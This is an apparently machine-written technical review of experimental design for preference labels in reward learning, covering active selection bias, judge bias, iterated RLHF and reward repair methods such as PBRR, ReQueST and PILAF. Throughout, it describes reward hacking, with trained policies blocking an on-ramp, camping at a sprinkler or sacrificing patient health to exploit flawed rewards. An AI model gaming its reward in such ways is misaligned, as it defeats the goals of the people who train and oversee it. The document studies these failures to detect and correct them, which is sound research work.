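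Later work guards against every departure from the model up to a given size, not just a quadratic one. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, gives the example of fitting a straight line over 40 evenly spaced points. Putting all the measurements at the two ends lowers the variance from 80 to about 54 but raises the worst-case squared bias from 1 to 20. Wiens proves that a design minimising a weighted sum of variance and worst-case bias also has the lowest variance possible under some cap on the bias, so an experimenter can set the most bias they will tolerate and compute the design from that.

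Measuring at isolated points is even riskier on a continuous range. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) cites a proof that any design with a positive share of its measurements on isolated points has unlimited worst-case error, because the true function may behave unusually at exactly those points. Robust fitting doesn't remove the need for a spread-out design. *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* (Hu and Wiens, 2026) shows that, for estimators that resist outlying or mistaken responses, the designs for ordinary least squares remain optimal in large samples after a small change to one constant.

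These results are for direct measurements, so the exact numbers will differ for comparisons made through the Bradley-Terry formula. More importantly, Box and Draper let the experimenter measure anywhere in the region of interest. For a reward, that region is the set of answers the trained policy will give. If those answers extend to length 4 and the pool stops at length 1, no choice of pairs from the pool can cover the region evenly.

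### Misspecification that a design can hide

Box and Draper also ask that a design make a bad model easy to detect, which D-optimal designs often fail to do. For a straight-line model, for example, a D-optimal design puts all the measurements at the two endpoints. A straight line can pass through any two averages, so no number of measurements at those endpoints can show that the model is wrong.

The same thing can happen inside a pool of comparisons. Suppose the pool has answers of length 0, 0.5 and 1, and judges rate answers of length 0.5 one point higher than the others. The D-optimal design for estimating a single weight on length uses only the widest pairs, 0 against 1. Judges split evenly on these pairs, so the estimated weight is about zero. The model fits the labels perfectly, and the team concludes that length doesn't matter.

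Random sampling gives the same weight, but with labels that contradict it. In a sample with 100 pairs of each kind, an answer of length 0.5 beats one of length 0 about 73 times, and an answer of length 1 beats one of length 0.5 about 27 times. The model predicts 50 wins in both cases, and each result is more than four standard errors away. Random sampling doesn't fix the reward, but the team can see from the labels that the reward needs another feature.

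### How active selection biases the sample

Active selection uses the fitted model to choose pairs, so a wrong model affects both the choice of data and the estimate. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people who choose between a gamble and no bet. From a pool of 200 gambles, the selection rule picked the one expected to give the most information about the model's parameters. When the simulated people followed the assumed theory (expected utility), active selection reached the best predictions faster than random sampling. When they followed a different theory of risky choice that the model couldn't reproduce, active selection settled at a systematically higher prediction error. The harm was generally greater when their choices departed further from the model.

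The harm comes from training on points unlike those on which the model will be used, so a non-adaptive design, computed before any labels arrive, can cause it too. Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in linear regression, where their rule is equivalent to Bayesian D-optimality and picks the same points whatever the responses are.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the parts of the error. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best available model for the cases of interest and $\hat f$ the fitted model. Averaged over those cases,

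$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f).$$

No choice of data changes the model's own error, $\mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)^2$. Designs aim to reduce the estimation error, $\mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2$. The product term can be positive or negative, depending on whether the two errors add or offset each other. Standard information-based selection ignores this term and how representative the data are. Tang and colleagues added both to their selection rule, which gave better predictions than rules based on information alone.

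They also prove an upper bound on the error, proportional to the largest ratio of a case's frequency in use to its frequency in training. With a D-optimal design on two kinds of pair, that ratio may be large. The pool has no answers of length 4, so for those the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Active selection can still outperform uniform sampling when the model is misspecified. The adaptive rule proposed in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) did so in simulations, but three existing rules based on informativeness did badly in the settings with discrete features, sometimes worse than uniform sampling.

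The Chatbot Arena experiment by Du and colleagues included a similar failure. Besides the designs reported earlier, they tried choosing the pairs with the least predictable outcomes. Training on these labels raised the average policy loss from 8.86 to 13.42 thousandths, almost three times the loss under random sampling. Unlike D-optimality, this rule ignores which directions the data already cover, so the result isn't evidence against designs that track the whole information matrix.

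### Random pairs, tests and reweighting

The protection that requires the fewest extra labels is to choose some pairs at random. As with the mixture of two designs described earlier, the number of extra labels is limited. If 10% of the labels go to random pairs, the team needs at most 11% more labels to match the precision of the design alone. Sloman and colleagues recommend such exploratory trials, together with tests for misspecification.

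To test the model, the team groups the random pairs by length, topic or another property that might matter, and compares the judges' picks in each group with the model's predictions. The team should first fit the model without these labels, because a flexible model can otherwise adjust to match them. Detecting a true win rate of 60% where the model predicts 50% takes about 200 labels in that group. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the 10% reserved for random pairs provides only 200 across all groups, so the test will find large errors on common kinds of answer but miss smaller or rarer ones.

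Sloman and colleagues also suggest assuming that responses are noisier than they appear, which removed the disadvantage of active selection in their regression simulations. But they measured error by the probability the model assigned to new observations, and this measure favours less certain models. A less certain reward model can still give its highest score to the wrong answer, so the assumption may do little to prevent exploitation.

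Reweighting tries to undo the bias in the sample. A pair that the design was ten times as likely to pick as random sampling would count for about a tenth as much in the fit. Beygelzimer (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, used weights of this kind to make actively trained classifiers consistent, meaning that they approach the best available model as labels accumulate. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a version for the usual case in which the team draws $M$ items from a fixed pool of $N$ without replacement. The $m$-th item drawn gets the weight

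$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right),$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked it. Under random sampling every weight is 1. The correction is exact only if every remaining item had some chance of selection. A team can ensure this by picking at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and following its usual rule otherwise.

This can lose most of the design's gain. Suppose a team draws 2,000 pairs from 28,000, picking at random with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and otherwise taking the top-ranked pair. The roughly 200 random picks then get weights between 9 and 10, and the other 1,800 get weights below 0.08. The random picks carry about 97% of the total weight, and the fit is about as precise as one based on 210 random labels. Rules that spread their probability over many pairs lose less of the gain.

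In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, reweighting improved linear regression but either didn't help or slightly harmed neural networks trained to recognise images. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Active selection overrepresents hard cases, which makes the average error look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. Their networks had about 80,000 parameters, so the finding may not apply to reward models with billions. They recommend reweighting for evaluation, where overfitting is not an issue. A team that has to test a reward model on actively chosen pairs can use it to estimate the model's accuracy over the whole pool.

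All three remedies are limited to answers in the pool. Random pairs and tests cover only those answers, and no weight can add an answer of length 4.

### Why low error does not guarantee a good policy

In their 2024 paper *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues study the general problem by comparing a learned reward's average error on the data distribution with the regret of the policy trained on that reward. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best one in true reward. For a fixed distribution that covers every possible output, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any error threshold, however small, there is some realistic data distribution on which a learned reward can meet the threshold and still produce a policy with high regret. They show that similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy.

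The length example shows how both results can hold. The linear reward is exact for lengths up to 1 and off by 3.0 points at length 4. Its average error is 0.03 if 1% of the test answers have length 4, and 0.0003 if 0.01% do. In both cases, a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer has a regret of 1.5 points, because it gives answers worth −1.0 when it could give answers worth 0.5. At a 1% share, an average error of 0.005 would limit the error at length 4 to 0.5 points, too little to make those answers score highest. The required accuracy depends on how rare the worst answers are in the data, which a team seldom knows.

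Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, trace exploitation to answers with few comparisons and distinguish two types. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer wins by luck, and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good answer that the initial model already favours loses by luck, and training produces a model worse than the initial one.

The proof for Type I uses three answers with rewards between 0 and 1. The best answer makes up more than half of the answers in the data, and a bad answer appears in only one comparison. With probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%, DPO and several related methods produce a policy that falls more than 0.15 short of the best policy in the class. The 10% matches a 37% chance that exactly one comparison includes the bad answer, multiplied by a 27% chance that a judge prefers it to an answer worth a full point more. The result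 holds for DPO at any strength of the KL penalty. A similar result for Type II gives a shortfall of more than 0.1 with the same probability, even when the initial model is the best in the class.

This error, unlike the one at length 4, comes from chance, and choosing pairs well can reduce it. If nine judges compare the bad answer with the better one, the chance that the bad answer wins a majority falls from 27% to about 7%. A design that gives more labels to rarely compared answers would help, provided the pool contains them.

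Rashidinejad and Tian change the training method instead. Their method for Type I, POWER, trains the policy against the least favourable reward that still fits the comparisons reasonably well, so a single lucky win has little effect. This solves the three-answer Type I example but not the Type II one, so they add labels that shift during training to keep the model close to its initial preferences wherever comparisons are scarce. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the combined method raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a language model as judge, by up to 13 points over DPO. The benchmark measures general answer quality, so the gain is only indirect evidence of less exploitation.

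POWER's guarantee also assumes that the true reward is in the family of rewards being considered. In the length example, every linear reward that fits 320 length labels reasonably well has a clearly positive length weight. Even the least favourable of these rewards scores length 4 above length 1, so this caution would not protect the policy.

### Errors that all judges share

Labels can also be systematically wrong. Suppose the true weight on length is zero, but every judge favours longer answers as if it were 0.3. The labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a length weight of 0.3. The reward model fits the labels, so a lack-of-fit test does not detect the bias, and more labels make the estimate of 0.3 more precise.

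Du and colleagues give a formula for how much biased labels reveal about the people whose preferences the team wants to learn. They model the log-odds of a judge's choice as the difference in human reward plus a term for that judge's bias. The information about the human weights is then

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the information there would be if the team knew the bias, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how far the two overlap. If the human weight and the bias both multiply the same difference in length, then $A = C = D$ and $I_{\text{eff}}$ is zero, whatever the design. Only labels from a trusted source can separate the two. With 50 trusted comparisons that differ by one unit in length, the standard error of the human weight is about 0.28, and a million more labels from the biased judges would not reduce it.

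When a bias varies across the pool, the choice of pairs can make it worse. Suppose a judge's weight on length is 0.2 too high for technical questions and 0.2 too low for casual ones. In a random sample with equal numbers of each, the errors roughly cancel. If technical pairs score as more informative and the design gives them 80% of the labels, the estimated weight on length is about 0.12 too high. Checking the judge against people on a random sample would not have revealed this, because the average error there was about zero.

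The bias-adjusted design that did best in the Chatbot Arena experiment avoids pairs on which human preference and judge bias are hard to tell apart, but it depends on a lot of human data. Du and colleagues used 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels to learn what the biases looked like, and added 32 to 512 new human labels in each run. In a separate simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 trusted ones, the adjusted design did worse than the unadjusted one when earlier comparisons were scarce, about as well when there were 960 of them, and better when there were 1,920.

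Several judges, like several reward models, help only where their errors differ. If one favours long answers and another short ones, their disagreement shows that at least one is biased, although not which. If all of them prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, only outside evidence, such as an answer key or judgments from experts with time to check the facts, will show it.

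## Drawing candidate answers from the policy being trained

In the length example, the team needed answers of length 4 to correct the reward, and it knew to ask for them. A team that doesn't know how its reward fails can find out by working in rounds, each time training a policy on the reward and looking at what the policy produces.

1. Fit the reward to the labels collected so far.
2. Train a policy on that reward, as hard as the final policy will be trained.
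3. Sample answers from the trained policy.
4. Ask judges to compare them with answers from a reference policy.
5. Add the new labels to the old ones and return to step 1.

Suppose the policy can give answers of length at most 4. After the first round of training, all its answers have length 4, and judges prefer them to reference answers of length 0 far less often than the learned reward predicts. Fifty such comparisons estimate the true reward gap between the two lengths, −1.0, with a standard error of about 0.32 if the reward has a feature for length beyond 1. The refitted reward then peaks near length 1, and the next policy's answers move toward that length.

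Drawing answers from the current policy doesn't make up for an inadequate reward model. If the learned reward stays linear in length, the next policy can switch to answers of length 0. Comparing these with reference answers of length 0 gives no information, so the policy stays half a point below the best.

Another reason DPO needs fresh answers is that its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of answers that judges have compared. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that some changes to the policy therefore leave the loss unchanged. For example, a policy could cut the probability of every compared answer to a tenth of its value and shift the rest to answers nobody has judged.

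A design that relies on the fitted reward could overlook the pairs that expose an exploit. If the learned reward puts the policy's answer 5 points above the reference answer, the outcome looks almost certain, and the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the label seem about 1/38 as informative as one on a toss-up with the same features. But that calculation assumes the fitted reward is right, which is what the comparison should test.

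### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) applies a version of this loop to control tasks that already have a hand-written reward. In one task, the policy controls a fleet of self-driving cars merging onto a highway, and the hand-written reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The trained policy blocks the on-ramp, so highway traffic flows fast but other vehicles can't join.

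Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here $\hat r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the hand-written reward, $s$ the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The correction is a neural network. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and samples $k$ runs from it and $k$ from a reference policy. Judges compare every run in the first group with every run in the second, which gives $k^2$ labels. PBRR then reinitializes the correction network and trains it on all the labels collected so far.

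The loss for this fit has three parts:

$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{win}})^2$$

$D^+$ contains the pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks the same way as the judges, and $D^-$ contains the others. $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a run $\tau$, with later steps discounted. The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The second discourages any correction to pairs that the hand-written reward ranks correctly.

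The third part matters when the hand-written reward ranks a pair wrongly. Suppose it gives the optimised run 10 points and the reference run 4, but judges prefer the reference run. Lowering the optimised run's score to 3 would fit the label as well as raising the reference run's score to 11. The third part penalises corrections to the winner's score, so it favours lowering the loser's. If the fit raised the winner's score instead, the next policy would tend to copy the reference policy. Lowering the loser's score leaves the scores of other behaviour unchanged, so the next policy tries whatever the hand-written reward ranks next.

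This works best when the hand-written reward scores bad behaviour too highly and is roughly right elsewhere. In the experiments, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as $D^+$ grows, so that the labels can eventually override this assumption.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the best case with a choice among $n$ actions. The hand-written reward ranks a bad action first and the truly best action second, and the reference policy takes the second-best action. One comparison moves the bad action down, and the next policy picks the best one. If the team instead drew pairs uniformly from all the actions, only a pair containing the bad action would help, and each draw would have a $2/n$ chance of producing one. Finding such a pair would take $n/2$ comparisons on average, or 50 for 100 actions.

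PBRR can stop too early. In one example, after the first correction, the policy picks an action that is better than the reference policy's but not the best. Judges confirm that ranking, the loss discourages further changes, and the policy never tries the best action.

### What the guarantee requires

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if a round leaves the policy unchanged, its true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's. Their proof uses regret, the amount by which the actions in a run fall short of the best available ones. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward has zero regret under that reward, so it ranks none of the policy's runs below a reference run. If judges have compared every such pair of runs and the learned reward agrees with all their labels, the true ranking is the same, so even the policy's worst run is at least as good as the reference policy's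 best.

The assumptions are strong. Judges must never make a mistake, must prefer the run with less regret rather than the one with more total reward, and must compare every run that either policy could produce. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing, and it guarantees little if the reference policy is poor.

A second theorem covers a variant with a fallback. When comparing the trained policy with the reference policy would be much less informative than the best alternative, the variant instead compares the two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain. If the true reward is linear in known features, the variant's total regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, which matches an earlier method up to a constant. Finding those two policies is intractable with neural-network rewards, so the main experiments omit the fallback and the bound doesn't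 apply to them.

### Results on four tasks

The experiments used four tasks in which the hand-written reward invites exploitation.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the trained policy does | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health | 1,521 |
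| Highway merging | Measures average speed | Blocks the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at a sprinkler | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

All the labels were simulated from the true reward, with errors drawn from a Bradley-Terry model. After two rounds, PBRR had a clearly higher true reward than every alternative on three tasks and matched the best alternative on highway merging. The main results were averaged over three seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six seeds, which they ran for fewer rounds on every task except the tomato grid. Across all nine seeds, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round on the same three tasks. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR once labelling had begun.

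One alternative learned a reward from scratch with an ensemble of five networks and sent judges the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. The pool it chose from included runs from the reference policy, so it could have chosen the same kind of pairs as PBRR. After 1,800 comparisons on the tomato grid, its learned reward favored standing on a tomato square over watering a new tomato, and its policy stayed on one square.

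That comparison changes the starting reward, the loss and the choice of pairs at once. An ablation separates the last two and shows that both contribute. With PBRR's pairs but only the ordinary preference loss, the true reward was lower and less stable on all four tasks. On the tomato grid, this version came to overvalue whatever the reference policy did. With PBRR's loss but pairs chosen by disagreement, the method needed more labels on every task except highway merging.

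No experiment tested uniform sampling of pairs, so the results don't show how much PBRR's way of choosing pairs improves on random choice. The gain may be modest if both methods draw on the same runs. With 19 runs from each policy, 361 of the 703 possible pairs contain one run from the trained policy and one from the reference policy. Even if only those pairs were useful, uniform sampling would need about twice as many labels.

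The closest test replaced half of each PBRR batch with pairs in which both runs came from the policy being trained. Early results were worse on the tomato and pandemic tasks, and results on insulin dosing declined later. But on the pandemic task, the mixed batches eventually did better than PBRR's usual batches. Much of PBRR's advantage may therefore come from its loss and from having both kinds of run in the pool.

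Even a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as one that imitated sensible behaviour, probably because it still gave judges something to compare with the exploit. The hand-written reward mattered more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network on the tomato grid, PBRR didn't reach near-optimal performance.

### Finding exploits before training a policy

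Training a policy in every round is expensive, and in a physical system the exploit itself may be dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid both problems by synthesising the behaviour that people judge. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model of how the environment behaves. It then searches for a run $\tau$ that maximises

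$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the run under the generative model and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$, which look for runs with high predicted reward, low predicted reward, strong disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, or little resemblance to earlier runs. People label each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two runs. The method refits the reward after each set of queries and searches again.

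ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is closely related to training with a KL penalty. Maximising $\hat r(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$ finds the most probable run under the distribution proportional to $p(\tau)\,e^{\hat r(\tau)/\lambda}$. This distribution is the exact solution of the training objective with $\beta = \lambda$ and $p$ as the reference policy. ReQueST can therefore show people a likely exploit before any policy has learned it.

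In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly extrapolated that going further that way was even better. The first runs with high predicted reward therefore ended in the far corner. After simulated users labelled that corner neutral, later high-reward runs clustered at the goal. The final agent never entered the trap, whereas agents whose rewards were learned from runs in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

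Those agents rarely saw the trap in training, so that result mainly shows the value of a wider pool. Reddy and colleagues also compared ReQueST with random draws from the same generative model, which is a fairer test of selection. ReQueST learned faster in navigation and handwritten digit classification, and earned a clearly higher true reward in a car-racing game. Each result is an average over three seeds.

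The search for exploits may not have produced this advantage. In navigation, leaving out the runs with high predicted reward did no harm, but leaving out those with the most disagreement did. In car racing, the runs with low predicted reward mattered most because they provided examples of driving off the road.

The best value of $\lambda$ also varied by task. In navigation, the search had to be able to place the agent anywhere on the map. In car racing, it worked best when restricted to sequences that were feasible under the generative model, since people may struggle to interpret unrealistic ones.

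### What to compare the policy's answers with

A fixed reference policy gives useful comparisons at first, when the trained policy may be worse, but later the trained policy may win almost every time. Li and Yan analyse an example with two good answers, one 2 points better than the other, and a bad answer that the reference policy nearly always gives. Judges prefer either good answer to the bad one, so the labels don't show which good answer is better. Li and Yan prove that the policy can stay below the optimum for thousands of rounds. However, they guarantee a shortfall of only 0.01 points, with a probability of at least 1/64, so this failure is possible but not necessarily common.

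They propose comparing each policy with the one from the previous round, which improves as training proceeds. They prove that, in a simplified setting without prompts, the average loss per round then shrinks towards zero without the exponential delays of the methods they criticise. A team could compare against the original reference policy in the first round or two, when gross exploits are likely, and against the previous round's policy after that.

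Many teams draw both answers from the current policy. Feng and colleagues show that DPO's updates then differ from those that would most directly raise the true reward, less the KL penalty. DPO weights each pair by the difference between the true and predicted chances of winning, while the more direct updates would weight it by the difference between the true and predicted reward gaps. When the true and predicted gaps are close, the first difference is about $p(1-p)$ times the second, where $p$ is the predicted chance of winning, so DPO gives too little weight to pairs for which $p$ is near 0 or 1.

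Their method, PILAF, compensates by drawing such pairs more often. It uses two variants of the current policy $\pi$:

$$\pi^{+} \propto \pi\, e^{\hat r}, \qquad \pi^{-} \propto \pi\, e^{-\hat r}, \qquad \hat r = \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

One variant of the current policy $\pi$ exaggerates what training has changed so far, and another partly reverses it. Some pairs contain two answers from $\pi$, and others contain one answer from each variant. With the right mixture and a weight for each prompt, a pair with a learned reward gap of $\Delta$ appears in proportion to $1 + \cosh \Delta$. This equals $1/(2p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability the learned reward assigns to one answer being preferred over the other, so it cancels the unwanted factor of $p(1-p)$ in DPO's update. The update then points in the direction that raises the true objective fastest, apart from a second-order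 error.

The practical version draws half its pairs in each way and applies the changes one word fragment at a time. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation, but no extra labels are needed. The adjustment is mild. At $\beta = 0.1$, if training has made an answer 150 times as likely as under the reference policy, $\pi^+$ raises its odds by a further factor of about 1.65.

Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using another 8-billion-parameter model to provide the labels and measure the true reward. PILAF makes no difference in the first round, because the current policy equals the reference policy. In the second round, PILAF reached a true reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 at 35.2 for ordinary sampling. With new labels collected at every training step, the final rewards were almost equal (−4.88 and −4.96),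 but PILAF again had a lower KL divergence, 15.4 instead of 21.5.

In another test, both methods started from a policy that had overfitted an old data set. Under ordinary sampling, the KL divergence rose quickly while the reward gains slowed. PILAF ended with a higher reward and a much lower KL divergence. This suggests that the choice of answers can help a policy recover from a bad start, but the evidence comes from one model and one simulated judge.

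### Does each round find a new exploit?

Correcting one error may simply lead the policy to exploit another. Suppose a reward model overrates ten kinds of worthless answer, each by a different amount. If each round corrects only the kind that the policy currently produces, the policy's answers stay worthless until all ten rounds are done. If each round also corrects related errors, removing about half of those remaining, four rounds are enough. Repeated rounds therefore help much more when the reward model generalises from one exploit to others.

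*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* reports the most direct test. In each of four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted small reward models and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against each one. After the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base model kept a positive gold reward even at high divergence. The gap between learned and gold reward shrank in each round, although some exploitation remained.

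Part of this improvement must have come from changing the source of the answers, not just from adding labels. One version discarded all earlier labels, so its fourth reward model learned from the same number of comparisons as its first and started from the same weights. That version still avoided the collapse, though it was run with only four seeds, while the others had eight.

Keeping all the labels worked better still, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. Old labels also help prevent a return to earlier errors. If the second policy writes only short answers and the team discards the first round's labels, the new reward has no training data showing that answers of length 4 are bad.

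The policy was harder to repair than the reward. When each round continued from the previous policy, training couldn't undo the damage from early exploitation, and the average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. When each round instead started partway between the previous policy and the point that policy had started from, the average gold reward rose steadily, but the worst seeds didn't recover.

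Some exploits remained beyond the KL divergences that the policies had covered, and in every round the distributions of learned and gold rewards moved apart again there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found a similar problem when they used PBRR's rewards to train new policies for longer than during the repair. The true reward stayed steady or improved on highway merging and the pandemic task, but it eventually declined on insulin dosing. They recommend training the final policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair.

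The objection is therefore partly right. Repeated rounds let a policy train further before the true reward falls, but they don't make the learned reward safe under unlimited optimisation. The evidence comes from simulated judges, and the loop can't correct a bias that every judge shares.

### How many rounds, how many labels and when to stop

Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, to predict the benefit of repetition. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout, the total gain is

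$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k).$$

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, $b\,d\log 2$, so the second round helps as much as the fifth through eighth combined. Adding rounds doesn't change $a$, so it doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise in the reward.

The formula can't hold for every $k$, because it implies that the highest achievable gain grows without limit, in proportion to the number of rounds. It also assumes that splitting the work doesn't make each reward model worse, which is doubtful if the rounds share a fixed label budget. In the four-round experiment, most of the benefit came in the first three rounds. With labels arriving weekly for six weeks, three to five rounds seems sensible.

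None of these experiments varied the number of labels per round while holding the total fixed, so the split is a matter of judgement. The first batch has to be large enough for the reward model to beat chance, or the first policy will exploit mostly noise. Later batches have to be large enough to catch exploits that appear in only some of the policy's answers. If an exploit appears in 5% of them, a batch of 50 comparisons, each with one answer from the policy, has an 8% chance of containing no examples of it, while a batch of 250 should contain about 12. A reasonable split of 2,000 labels is 1,000 in the first round, 250 in each of three later rounds and 250 on the final policy.

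Each new batch also tests the old reward on the kind of answers that training selects. Before refitting, the team should compare the judges' picks with the reward's predictions. If the reward predicts that the new policy will win 85% of comparisons but it wins only 60%, the policy is exploiting the reward and another round is worthwhile. With 250 labels, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 3 percentage points. The team can stop when the predictions match the judges' picks and the new policy no longer improves on the previous one. As with random pairs, the team should also check suspect groups, such as long or confident answers, separately.

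Reddy and colleagues also suggest checking by eye whether to stop labelling. People can stop when the behaviour with the highest predicted reward looks good, the behaviour with the lowest looks bad, and the cases on which the ensemble disagrees are also hard for people to judge.

These checks are informative only if the team trains each policy as hard as it will train the final one. Every refit also leads to a new policy that nobody has judged, so the team should use the last batch to test that policy rather than to refit again. If the new policy turns out worse than an earlier one, the team can use the earlier one.

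## How far apart the two compared answers should be

A team filling a batch also has to decide whether to show judges two answers of nearly equal quality or two where one is clearly better. Some published methods look for near-ties because the fitted model can't predict which answer judges will pick. Others discard near-ties as noise and keep pairs with an obvious winner. These methods disagree mostly because some are meant to estimate a reward from judges' picks and others to train a policy on a reward the team already has. The rest of the disagreement depends on how judges behave when a choice is hard.

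### Information and the score gap

When a team picks from a finished pool, it can't change the answers' features. Among pairs with similar feature differences, the factor $p(1-p)$ then favours close scores. The best gap is quite different if the team can choose how far apart the answers are, for example by asking a model for answers of set lengths. Let the two answers differ by $x$ units in one feature with weight $w$, so that the score gap is $g = wx$. The label's information about $w$ is

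$$x^2\,p(1-p) = \frac{1}{w^2}\; g^2\, p(1-p).$$

Moving the two answers further apart increases $x^2$ but makes the result of the comparison more predictable. Setting the derivative to zero gives $g \tanh(g/2) = 2$, which holds when the gap $g$ is about 2.4.

| Score gap | Better answer wins | Features fixed: $p(1-p)$ | Spread free: $g^2 p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
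| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

So a near-tie is the best pair in one column and worthless in the other. Two answers that are identical except for a slight difference in length are a near-tie because there is almost nothing to compare.

The best spread depends on $w$, which the team is trying to learn. If it aims for a gap of 2.4 and the true weight is three times its guess, the real gap is 7.2 and each label carries 9% of the information that the best pair would give. If the true weight is a third of the guess, the figure is 31%. A team with only a vague idea of the weight should therefore make its pairs somewhat too narrow. The exception is a feature that judges may not care about at all. If $w$ is zero, the result stays a toss-up at any spread and the information, $x^2/4$, keeps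 growing, so the widest pairs are best. (They can also hide a preference for medium values, as in the earlier example of answers of length 0, 0.5 and 1, so some pairs should include the middle.)

With several features, two answers can differ a great deal and still have equal scores. Suppose judges value quality at 1 point per unit and length at 0.25. An answer that is one unit better then ties with one that is four units longer. A hundred labels on such pairs estimate $w_{\text{quality}} - 4w_{\text{length}}$ with a standard error of 0.2, which measures the trade-off between quality and length precisely. But weights of 2 and 0.5 fit those labels equally well, and so do −1 and −0.25. Pairs with a clear winner are needed to determine the sign and scale. Best-of-n needs only the trade-off and the sign, while training with a KL penalty also needs the scale.

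### Settling which answer is better

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, by Zhao and Jun, combines the preference for near-ties with the preference for uncertain pairs. Besides the design described earlier, which divides uncertainty by the gap, it proposes a simpler rule for choosing one pair at a time. The rule subtracts the size of each pair's estimated score gap from that estimate's margin of error, then picks the pair with the largest result, whose winner is least settled. Three invented pairs show how this rule differs from the alternatives.

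| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

A G-optimal rule, which uses only the margin of error, would choose A, even though A's winner is already clear. A rule that picks near-ties would choose B, and the new rule chooses C.

Zhao and Jun analyse a case with $d$ pairs, each differing by one unit in a feature of its own. Every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small number $\epsilon$. The G-optimal rule spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair gets as many labels as the hardest one needs, and the total number of labels grows as $d/\epsilon^2$. The new rule stops labelling each easy pair once its winner is settled, so its total grows as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Settling a winner with 95% confidence takes about 20 labels at a gap of 1 and about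 1,500 at a gap of 0.1. With 100 pairs, the new rule therefore needs about 3,500 labels and the G-optimal rule more than 150,000.

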